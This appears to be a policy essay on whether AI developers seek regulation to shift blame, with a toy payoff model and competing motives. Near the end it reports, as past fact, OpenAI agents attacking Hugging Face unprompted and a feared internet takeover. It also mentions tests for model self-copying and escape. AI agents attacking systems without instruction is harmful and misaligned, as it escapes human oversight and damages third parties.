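# Blame displacement as a motive for AI developers to seek regulation

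## What it means to shift blame, and which decisions AI developers face

Blame displacement means moving responsibility for a decision, and the penalty if it goes wrong, to another body such as a regulator. It is one explanation for why several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have taken the unusual step of asking governments to regulate them. The best known of these companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to this explanation, they expect to be blamed for choices they would rather not make alone, and a regulator could take over both the choices and the blame.

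Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to voice something like this in a November 2025 *60 Minutes* interview with Anderson Cooper. Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" and gave this as one reason he had always advocated regulation (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). When Cooper asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, so the companies were largely policing themselves.

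Taken literally, Amodei objected to who makes the decisions. He did not address who should pay or be criticized when a decision turns out badly. An executive who wanted to avoid blame could have made the same remark, but so could one who would accept the blame and thinks unelected people have no right to such power. A third possible motive is regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the regulated companies, often by burdening their competitors. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of this when it publicized a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, arguing that the company wanted rules that would eliminate open-source models. Other critics called Anthropic's warnings "safety theater," meaning good branding without firm commitments. Amodei denied this and told CBS that people can already verify some of the company's claims, while others depend on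 the future. In February 2026 he was still uneasy, telling a podcast that power had concentrated "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). The repetition suggests a settled view but does not help much in choosing among the motives.

### Three burdens

The responsibility that a company might want to shed has at least three parts. The first is liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, which injured people usually enforce through lawsuits. In 2025, for example, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself. The second is public blame, which can bring lost customers, hostile hearings and a damaged reputation even without a court case.

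Individuals can feel the personal weight of deciding even when nobody has sued or complained. *‘I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched’* (Roytburg, 2025) collects remarks Altman made to Tucker Carlson in September 2025. Altman said he lost sleep over small choices about how a model behaves, because each one reaches hundreds of millions of people. As an example, he said that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week. If a tenth of them use ChatGPT, he reasoned, roughly 1,500 may have talked to it beforehand, and "we probably didn't save their lives."

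The same interview contains some of the better evidence against blame displacement as a motive. Carlson pressed Altman on who had made the moral choices built into ChatGPT, and Altman answered, "The person you should hold accountable is me." People trying to escape public blame do not usually volunteer for it. But Altman risked little by saying this, because he was talking about the written rules for the model's behavior and conceded nothing in the Raine case or any other.

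Relieving one burden can leave the others unchanged. A regulator's approval might make an executive feel less guilty while leaving the company fully open to lawsuits, and a statute that blocked the lawsuits might make the public angrier. The retained blame share is the fraction of blame and liability that stays with a company after another body has made or approved the decision. It ranges from 0, when the company keeps none, to 1, when it keeps all. There is no reason to expect the share to be the same for legal liability as for public blame.

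### Handing over a decision, sharing it, and taking advice

Decision authority is the power to make the final choice, rather than to advise on it or carry it out. A company can give that power to outsiders, share it with them so that neither side can proceed alone, or keep it while listening to them.

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, Altman offered to give up much of developers' control over these decisions. According to the official record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) extended licensing or registration to the development of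 powerful models as well as their release, "alongside incentives for full compliance" that it did not specify.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman, "why are you so willing to have an agency?" Altman replied that the technology had serious downsides as well as benefits. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, Altman said, "I love my current job." The industry was already divided, since Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, did not think a new agency was necessary.

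Graham also asked whether an injured person could sue OpenAI. Altman first called this beyond his legal expertise, then said that companies should bear clear responsibility. He disclaimed the protection of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post. He was thus offering to give up decision authority without asking for relief from liability in return. This is some evidence against the idea that developers want regulation mainly as protection from lawsuits, but it is weak, because a developer would be unlikely to request such protection while being questioned by a senator.

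Taking advice is a much smaller step than handing over the decision. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could take certain actions on its own. The tests informed the release decision, but OpenAI made it. The US government's review of OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 worked the same way. Altman called the process voluntary and added, "But we of course did it," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

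That "of course" suggests that it can be hard to separate a company's decision from a government's. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners after pressure from the Trump administration, and opened them to the public once it had, by its own account, a green light from government leaders (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI announced the release, but the decision appears to have been shared. Governments can also make the decision themselves. Export controls from the Commerce Department briefly forced Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company in that position may receive less blame afterward, but this isn't evidence of its motive because it didn't seek that relief.

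### The hard calls

A hard call is a decision with no clearly right answer and a serious cost either way. Frontier developers face at least four kinds.

**Releasing or withholding a model.** Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests new models, told CBS that the capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon are usually the ones that could help make vaccines. Withholding a model therefore also harms people, though nobody can identify them. Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) described staff at both companies who, by November 2026, doubted that their strongest internal models were fit for release. But not every unreleased model involves a difficult decision. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, which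 the company described as one of many exploratory versions never meant for the public. Anthropic's own staff used Model 2 heavily, which carries different risks.

**Setting an acceptable level of risk.** In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. At the start of September the company announced that Astra had reached its "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that it would still release the model broadly, at first reserving the strongest hacking capabilities for trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI set this threshold itself, although a threshold looks like an external rule, and also judged that restricting access was a sufficient response to crossing it.

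**Permitting military or surveillance uses.** A dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department in early 2026 ended with the department cutting its use of Anthropic's model, Claude, and labeling the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics say its agreement could allow surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic lost a customer by refusing, and its refusal did not keep AI out of the classified networks. A developer may also not know what it has permitted. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Carlson asked whether OpenAI's technology would play a part in decisions to kill. Altman did not know how soldiers used ChatGPT, but suspected that many asked it for advice.

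One decision developers face is whether to slow down while rivals continue. A company that pauses may lose its lead, and if a more careless rival takes that lead, the pause may not make anyone safer. On resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, a researcher named Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). The month before, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached different conclusions about pausing within days of each other. Altman justified slowing Astra by saying OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety work. Anthropic held that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treats this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. The companies were judging different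 models, so their conclusions are not directly comparable, but no outside body was in a position to settle the disagreement.

### Who pays when a model does harm

Whether a company can avoid liability for a difficult decision depends on a few legal tools. In a hypothetical case, a company called Harrow releases a model. A criminal uses it to break into a hospital's computers and vanishes, and the hospital loses $100 million.

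| Legal tool | What it is | Who bears the $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | A legal duty to pay for harm one has caused | Harrow, if the hospital proves its case; otherwise the hospital |
| Pre-release approval | A rule under which nobody may sell or release a product until an authority permits it | The same as under liability alone, unless the statute adds a protection |
| Third-party audit | An outside organization's check of the model against a standard | Usually the same again; the auditor may owe a share if the law makes auditors answer for faulty work |
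| Safe harbor | A legal rule that protects a company from liability if it has met stated conditions | The hospital, if Harrow met the conditions |
| Compliance defense | The argument that a company that followed the regulator's rules should not be liable for the harm that followed | The hospital, if the court accepts the argument; Harrow may still pay if it does not |
| Preemption | The displacement of state law, including state lawsuits, by federal law | The hospital, if federal law bars its suit and offers no substitute |

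The regulator does not appear in the last column. American law largely protects federal agencies from lawsuits over discretionary choices such as approving a product, so the hospital could rarely recover its money from the regulator that approved the model. Harrow can shift public blame to the regulator, but generally not the financial loss. When a legal rule releases Harrow, the hospital or its insurer bears that loss.

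Pre-release approval alone shifts decision authority but does not change who pays for harm. A company that wanted protection from lawsuits would also need a safe harbor, a compliance defense or preemption, which differ in how much certainty they give. A legislature writes a safe harbor in advance, so Harrow can know before release roughly what protection it has. Harrow can raise a compliance defense only after the harm, and a court may decide that the regulator's rules were only a minimum. Preemption can be the most sweeping, because most American injury suits rest on state law, and a federal statute might end the hospital's case before the court considers how careful Harrow had been.

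An audit can help an AI developer evade liability or help others establish it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, collected public comments on AI accountability. Its *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) cites a warning from one commenter, the Future Society, about "liability-washing", or hiring outside auditors to evade liability. The same group opposed making auditors absolutely liable, since they may be unable to check for novel risks. Yet a published audit could also give the hospital evidence it would otherwise lack. This is more likely with embedded evaluators, outside assessors whose continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company lets them see more than a visiting auditor would. Only a few commenters addressed safe harbors. Some doubted that AI companies should have them, while a number favored protecting researchers who test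 AI systems in good faith.

### Why motive is hard to observe

When Altman returned to the Senate two years after asking for a licensing agency, Senator Ted Cruz asked how a heavy-handed, European-style approval process would affect America's chances in the AI race. Altman said it would be "disastrous." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, describes a notable shift in posture among industry leaders, and Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) points out that a different party now held power. Altman's two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since the 2023 proposal covered only models above a capability threshold, but the emphasis clearly changed. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, quotes the commentator Peter Wildeford, whose main guess was that Altman was representing his business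 and fitting in with the mood. By late 2026, some developers were again asking for the government to have the power to block models.

If positions follow the audience this closely, a single statement may be better evidence about the audience than about the speaker. Blame displacement is also hard to detect because a company that wants someone else to take the blame has good reason not to admit it, since the admission would itself attract blame. People within a company also have different concerns. Its lawyers may worry about lawsuits, its policy staff about competitors, and its chief executive about emergencies in the middle of the night.

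It therefore makes sense to compare what companies say with what they lobby for and with what they do when a rule binds them. Statements are easy to make, while lobbying takes money and goodwill and produces bills and proposals that anyone can check for a liability shield. Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI safety rules and opposes groups backed by OpenAI's investors, is stronger evidence than any interview that the company wants regulation, though it doesn't show why. Conduct under a binding rule is the hardest to fake, since the company must then disclose, wait or pay, but it is also the scarcest evidence. When Rogelberg surveyed the field in February 2026, 38 states had adopted AI transparency and safety measures, but there was still no federal AI safety rule for developers.

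## The case that developers want to hand over responsibility

Political scientists developed the idea of blame displacement to explain why elected politicians give power away. In 1982 Morris Fiorina asked why Congress sometimes creates a regulatory agency when it could write a specific law and leave the courts to enforce it. Aranson, Gellhorn and Robinson (1982), in *A Theory of Legislative Delegation*, explain his answer. A member of Congress who votes for a specific law gets all the credit from the people it helps and all the blame from the people it hurts. If an agency enforces the rule instead, the agency gets some of both. The member will prefer an agency when it takes away more blame than credit. The Cato Institute's *Restoring Representative Government* gives the example of tariffs. Legislators who let the president impose them can take credit for protecting domestic producers, while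 the president takes the blame for more expensive imports.

Aranson and colleagues point out that organized groups usually know which legislators to thank or punish even when an agency makes the decision, while the general public often does not. Delegation therefore works best for a legislator when the winners are organized and the losers are scattered. Agencies can bear unpopularity better than legislators because their officials do not face elections. Legislators may benefit from an agency's unpopularity by criticizing the agency in public and helping constituents who have trouble with it. Delegation also suits legislators who do not know what their constituents want, because a vague instruction to an agency lets them avoid taking a position.

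Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued more broadly that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains (negativity bias). On this account, a policy that takes from one group of voters and gives the same amount to another group of equal size will lose a politician support. Weaver wrote that politicians respond by keeping awkward issues off the agenda, finding scapegoats or passing the buck. They also give up discretion, even when using it could win them credit, which is the closest parallel to a company asking a government to restrain it. The think tank Brookings (2013) describes one way to give up discretion, a mechanism that triggers an unpopular change at a later date, but cautions that all such strategies have drawbacks.

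In *The Blame Game* (2010), Hood examines how blame avoidance shapes the ordinary running of public organizations. Boerbaitz's *Book Review — The Blame Game* summarizes the three strategies Hood identifies. Officials using a presentational strategy try to change how people see an event, by spinning the story or keeping a low profile. An agency strategy changes who is formally responsible, as when a director gives an advisory board tasks the director's office used to handle. A policy strategy changes what the organization does, for example by having staff follow a strict protocol. Andrew Massey, a professor of politics who also reviewed the book, says that Hood expects blame avoidance wherever people have a motive and an opportunity, and that the argument matters to corporate managers too.

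AI developers do things that resemble each of these strategies. Their public warnings could work as presentation. A risk threshold like the one OpenAI set for Astra could work as a policy strategy, because the company can say afterward that it followed its procedure. A request for pre-release approval would be an agency strategy, the only one of the three that moves the authority to decide out of the company.

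### When a company delegates to a state

The requests became much more explicit in late 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on November 30 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators and government power to block a model's training or release. The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI co-founder, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Under their plan, developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

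When Fiorina's legislators delegate a decision, they lose credit along with blame. A developer whose model passes a government review still has its name on the product and collects the revenue. If the approval shifts some of the blame to the government, the developer can still keep most of the benefits.

A developer would have much less control over a regulator than Congress does. Congress can cut an agency's budget or summon its officials, and Aranson and colleagues note that agencies are more responsive to legislators' demands than courts are. A developer can lobby a regulator but cannot instruct or dismiss it. In the usual corporate example of blame displacement, managers blame their own employees. Neil Mitchell, who wrote *Why Delegate?* (2021), describes Volkswagen's response when outsiders discovered that its cars contained software for cheating emissions tests. The head of the company's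 American business told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. A *New York Times* investigation later revealed that the engineers had sought approval from top management from the beginning. An AI developer would instead be passing blame to a government, which can dispute the claim and open an investigation.

A government can also use its power in ways the company dislikes. After US export controls hit Anthropic's models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government had shown it could stop a frontier model but had not settled who should make that decision, what evidence should trigger it or how the public would know it was justified. Earlier that month, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block deployment, and he did so again in November. He evidently still thought this power was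 worth having, although he may have wanted a formal process because the improvised one had gone badly.

Theories of blame avoidance give developers some reason to doubt that a regulator would accept the blame, since government officials want to avoid it too. If a regulator approved a model that later caused a disaster, its staff would have a strong incentive to say that the company had withheld information. Officials who expect criticism for approving a dangerous model, but little for delaying a useful one, may also reject too many models.

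But a request for regulation might protect a company even if no law follows. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei published an essay calling for oversight in September 2026, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. If a disaster had happened then, developers could truthfully have said that they had asked for limits and Congress had not acted. This would be a presentational strategy in Hood's sense, with no compliance costs or delay. But it could backfire, because a company that warns about a danger and then releases the product gives injured people evidence that it foresaw the harm.

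### A small model of the choice

A simple calculation can show when a company that cares only about its own payoff would want pre-release approval. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let V be the value of a release to the company and p the chance that the release causes serious harm. B is the company's loss if harm follows its own decision, including lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation. A company that decides alone can expect:

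V − pB

Under pre-release approval, the regulator blocks the release with probability q, and a blocked release is worth nothing. The model assumes that blocking is unrelated to harm, so the regulator is no better than chance at spotting dangerous models. The company pays C for compliance and delay whatever the regulator decides. If an approved model causes harm, the company bears only a fraction s of the loss B, where s is its retained blame share. It can now expect:

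(1 − q)(V − psB) − C

Suppose that V = 100, p = 0.02, B = 2,000, q = 0.1 and C = 10. Deciding alone yields 100 − 40 = 60. The payoff from approval depends on s:

| Retained blame share (s) | Payoff from approval | Difference from deciding alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | +20 |
| 0.4 | 65.6 | +5.6 |
| 5/9 (about 0.56) | 60 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 54.8 | −5.2 |
| 1 | 44 | −16 |

A company that expected to keep 40% of the blame would support approval, while one that expected to keep 70% would oppose it. Setting the two payoffs equal gives the share at which the company is indifferent:

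s = (pB − qV − C) / ((1 − q)pB)

With these numbers, approval is worthwhile for a company only if it removes at least four ninths of the blame. If shifting blame is the company's motive, its support for approval depends on how much blame it believes the regulator will take on.

The expected blame also has to be large. If the chance of harm were 0.01 instead of 0.02, deciding alone would yield 80, and approval would yield no more than 80 even if the regulator took all the blame. Blame displacement should therefore appeal most to companies that think their products could cause a disaster. Developers asked for regulation more insistently as their models became more dangerous, which fits this prediction, but sincere concern about safety would produce the same pattern.

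Delay may cost developers more than the example assumes. *What Should Be Done* says that companies recoup a significant fraction of a frontier model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If the cost of delay, C, were 20 instead of 10, approval would yield only 55.6 at a retained share of 0.4, and the company would rather decide alone. A delay that applied equally to competitors would presumably cost less, so a company has reason to prefer a law to a voluntary review.

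A company can also try to keep q low by limiting the regulator's power to refuse. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, calls the bill "remarkably self-serving." It could serve a company's interests by lowering q. In the model, if q fell to 0.01, the company would gain from approval as long as it kept less than about 73% of the blame.

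But a weak regulator probably takes less blame. An agency that can intervene only when catastrophe is imminent has not approved the other releases, so those remain the company's decisions. A developer is therefore unlikely to get a regulator that almost never refuses a release but takes most of the blame when something goes wrong.

Fiorina's point about organized groups suggests another limit. A hospital that loses $100 million, or a family that loses a child, can usually identify the company whose model was involved and has strong reasons to pursue it. People who each suffer a small share of a widespread harm may have only a general sense that the government should have stopped it. Approval would then remove less of the developer's blame for harm to identifiable victims, who are also the most likely to sue.

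The model treats the company as a single decision-maker, but an executive's feelings of guilt may not match the company's gains and losses. Mitchell mentions experimental evidence that delegation lets people distance themselves psychologically from wrongdoing. An executive could therefore want a regulator even if s were 1.

### Who has made this argument about AI

Few writers have applied the blame argument to AI developers, and the clearest examples are two short pieces of journalism. After Altman's Senate testimony in 2023, Open Magazine's *How to Preempt Responsibility* asked whether AI entrepreneurs cared about the effects of their work or wanted to escape responsibility for its dangers in advance. It allowed that the desire for regulation might be genuine. It also noted that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling users that the chatbot made up facts, and asked why the company wanted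 the government to regulate problems it could address itself. This challenge is fair where a company can fix a known fault alone, but it has less force for decisions such as whether to pause while rivals continue.

The technology site TechRound made a similar argument in June 2026, after Altman told G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." It said the people who had built the technology were asking someone else to be responsible for it, and compared this to handing someone a lit firework. But it agreed with Altman that responsibility should not rest with the developers. Both articles rely on how strange it looks for a company to ask for regulation, and neither presents evidence of what the executives privately wanted.

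More prominent commentators have interpreted the requests differently. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November proposals regulatory capture, because large companies could absorb the costs and startups could not. VandeHei and Allen thought the developers were admitting that they did not trust themselves or each other. The case for blame displacement therefore rests mostly on an analogy with legislators and on the incentives a company would have if regulators did take the blame.

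### Evasion and legitimacy

Developers could want to hand over responsibility for two different reasons. They may want to avoid the penalty if a decision goes wrong, or they may believe that unelected people should not make decisions with such large effects on everyone else.

Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, defended the legitimacy version at a conference in April 2024. Pringle (2024), in *Asking Big Tech to police AI is like turning to ‘oil companies*, quotes him as saying "companies shouldn't even have to answer" society-wide questions about AI. He compared AI companies to oil companies, which in his view are not responsible for solving climate change. He said governments should stop oil companies from causing it "or at least make them pay to clean it up."

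In his second remark, Leahy wanted governments to set the limits and was also willing to make companies pay for the damage they caused. In the model, approval leaves a company 16 worse off if it gives up the decision but keeps all the blame (a retained share of 1). A company would accept that loss if it cared enough about legitimacy, but not if it only wanted to avoid blame.

The wording of a request doesn't reliably show whether a developer is concerned about legitimacy or wants to avoid blame. Altman's advice to the G7 sounds like an argument about legitimacy, but an executive trying to avoid blame could have said the same thing. The same is true of Amodei's remark that nobody had elected him. Some requests would also serve both purposes. In early 2023 OpenAI said that public standards were important for deciding when to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use, according to a collection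 of statements compiled by the research group AI Impacts (2023). Such standards would give the public some say in the rules, and would also let the company argue after an accident that it had followed them.

The decisions a company offers to give up, and what it wants in return, are useful evidence of its motive. A company trying to avoid blame would hand over the decisions most likely to end in disaster, keep the profitable ones and ask for legal protection. A company concerned about legitimacy should also be willing to give up decisions that are popular or that bring it power, and to accept a regulator that may refuse it. Anthropic's draft bill doesn't fit the second motive well, since it leaves everything short of a catastrophe to the company. But Anthropic may have asked only for what it thought Congress would pass.

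The choice of regulator matters too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block releases from its first day, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, starting with voluntary reviews. An industry-funded body is a weaker answer to the complaint that companies have too much power. It might also shift less blame away from the companies, because critics could say they were still judging themselves.

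An executive can sincerely believe that a democratic government should decide when to release a dangerous model and also be relieved that somebody else will have to defend the decision.

### Ordinary reasons for delegating

Most delegation may have little to do with blame. *Democratic Rulemaking* (de Figueiredo and Stiglitz, 2015) attributes delegation mainly to legislatures' lack of time and expertise to work out detailed rules for a modern society. In 2013, US agencies completed more than 2,800 rules, while Congress passed 72 public laws. The paper includes blame among several additional explanations. Another is that delegation helps a government commit to a policy, as when it gives an independent central bank the job of keeping inflation low.

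The argument from expertise is weaker for AI developers, who generally know more about their models than any government does. TechRound asked how governments could govern something they do not fully understand. But a government may have intelligence about weapons and attackers that a company lacks, and it can compare models from several developers and legally bind them all. Amodei said he wanted legislation because only a legal mandate could "ensure universal compliance."

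A competent regulator could be worth having even if it took none of the blame. Suppose it still blocked 10% of releases, including half of the harmful ones. The chance of releasing a harmful model would fall from 0.02 to 0.01. A company that kept all the blame would then expect 90 − 20 − 10 = 60, the same as if it decided alone. If the regulator were any better at finding harmful models, even a selfish company would prefer to need approval while keeping all the blame.

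Aranson and colleagues doubt that efficiency explains why Congress delegates. Its members put up with tedious detail when it suits them, such as when they handle constituents' individual problems, and efficiency alone does not explain why they delegate some matters and keep others. Developers similarly make countless technical decisions without asking for a regulator, and concentrate their requests on decisions that could end in catastrophe. Blame displacement would predict this pattern, but government intelligence and the power to bind competitors would also be most useful for these decisions, so the pattern does not rule out the ordinary explanation.

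Boerbaitz raises a similar problem with Hood's theory. To show that someone is avoiding blame, a researcher must either uncover the person's real motive or infer it from the results, but an arrangement that deflects blame may also make an organization work better. Hood responds that researchers do not always have to choose between these explanations, because the same reform may do both.

A good reason for delegating can even make blame displacement easier. De Figueiredo and Stiglitz discuss why voters don't blame legislators for the decision to delegate, which is a puzzle for Fiorina's theory. One answer is that voters can't tell whether a legislator delegated for a good reason, such as an agency's expertise, or a bad one. If the public has the same difficulty with AI companies, a developer that needs a regulator's help is also in the best position to shift blame to the regulator.

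## Three other explanations for developers' support of regulation

Most people who have tried to explain why AI developers ask for regulation do not mention blame. Critics usually say that the companies want an advantage over their competitors or hope to avoid a harsher law. The companies say that slowing down would hurt any one of them unless the others had to slow down too.

### Competitive advantage

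In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly for their benefit. This contradicted the common view that governments impose regulation to protect the public. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from government: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products and fixed prices. As one example, he noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new airline onto the major routes since its creation in 1938.

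Stigler's reasoning resembles Fiorina's point about organized groups, with companies as the organized winners and their customers as the scattered losers. But Stigler also thought that regulation had drawbacks for an industry. Small companies can have influence over a regulator out of proportion to their market share, official procedures are expensive, and outsiders gain a say in the industry's affairs. A large AI developer that asks for a regulator takes the same risks.

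Rules can favor large companies even if nobody intends it, because some compliance costs hardly vary with a company's size. Suppose a law requires audits and risk reports that cost every developer $20 million a year. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue in August 2026 at an annual rate of $65 billion. The other two companies in this table are invented.

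| Company | Annual revenue | Cost of compliance | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | $20 million | 0.03% |
| Mid-sized developer | $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| Startup | $50 million | $20 million | 40% |

The startup might well give up. If the law kept out competitors who would have taken 1% of Anthropic's sales, it would protect $650 million of revenue at a cost of $20 million.

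David Sacks made this charge against Amodei repeatedly in 2026. In August he said that a regulatory agency, which he called "a DMV for AI," would leave models waiting in long queues and handicap the United States against China. The night after Amodei published an essay in September calling for slower development, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that a refusal would reveal "just another bid for regulatory capture" or "an election-season psyop" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). VandeHei and Allen report that by early December he had repeated the charge against Amodei's second essay, adding that its proposals would not work for the many small custom models businesses were adopting.

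Amodei had already answered the general charge in August, saying that Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that would slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it had supported exempted companies below a certain level of revenue or training costs, or applied only to the most advanced models. In the example above, an exemption for companies with revenue under $500 million would cover the startup. The mid-sized developer would still pay 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic, so the exemption would not help a company that was just becoming a serious competitor. Even so, training a frontier model costs far more than $20 million, and a company that can afford the training can probably afford the audits.

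Exemptions may also cover some dangerous models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. If regulators responded by extending the rules to small developers, Sacks's objection would become much stronger.

The argument about fixed costs applies less well to Amodei's proposals for slowing development. In November he suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. This would hurt the leading companies the most, and exempt competitors could use the time to catch up. But if every serious competitor has to pause, the leading company keeps its lead. The technology critic Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). In his September essay, Amodei promised that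 coordination would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage."

Karpf also argues that Amodei wants governments to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its rivals more. But it could remove one of Anthropic's advantages. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once candidates gave them this reason. If the law required the practice of every developer, it would no longer draw recruits to Anthropic in particular.

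### Heading off a harsher law

A company that expects regulation may prefer to help write it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that Congress will pass a ban that would cost the developer 100. Its expected loss is 30, so it would gain by supporting a milder law that cost it 20 and satisfied Congress. If the chance of a ban were only 10%, the expected loss would be 10 and the developer would do better to oppose both laws. Developers with this motive would therefore ask for regulation when a harsher law becomes more likely.

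A harsher law looked more likely in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in a public post that called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping human control. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. With the midterm elections 51 days away, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and act on AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "that's not on its terms."

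An Associated Press analysis published by ABC News later that month, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), added investors to this account. According to the analysis, the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed money before going public. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies appeared to want public favor and to be setting the terms of their own safety procedures. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk drew attention away from existing dangers, such as military uses of AI, which put the companies in a more comfortable position.

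Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Anthropic's reply is somewhat convincing, because Altman had asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and on June 4, 2026, three months before Coxon resigned, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. Amodei's second essay appeared on November 30, after the elections, so Sacks's idea of an election-season stunt does not explain it. The threat of a harsher law might explain it, since the new Congress could still pass one.

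The evidence on stock listings is mixed. On the day Altman endorsed Amodei's September essay, *Fortune* released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic kept preparing to list its shares. Karpf believes Amodei's concern about AI is genuine, but takes those preparations as a sign that Amodei's commercial ambitions come first.

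Warning people that a product may be catastrophic is also a risky way to win their favor. In August the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for adding to public hostility toward AI. Amodei denied that warnings were the main cause and said companies could not repair trust with "a glitzy marketing campaign" when they had not yet delivered the promised benefits.

The requests also annoyed President Donald Trump, who dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax and asked why industry leaders wanted rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A developer that cared only about its standing with the administration would have kept quiet. The wish to avoid a harsher law better explains the timing of some requests than why developers made them at all.

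### A race that nobody wants to leave alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, Amodei gave his own reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which he thought could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

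He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators from groups such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, but the other two needed cooperation.

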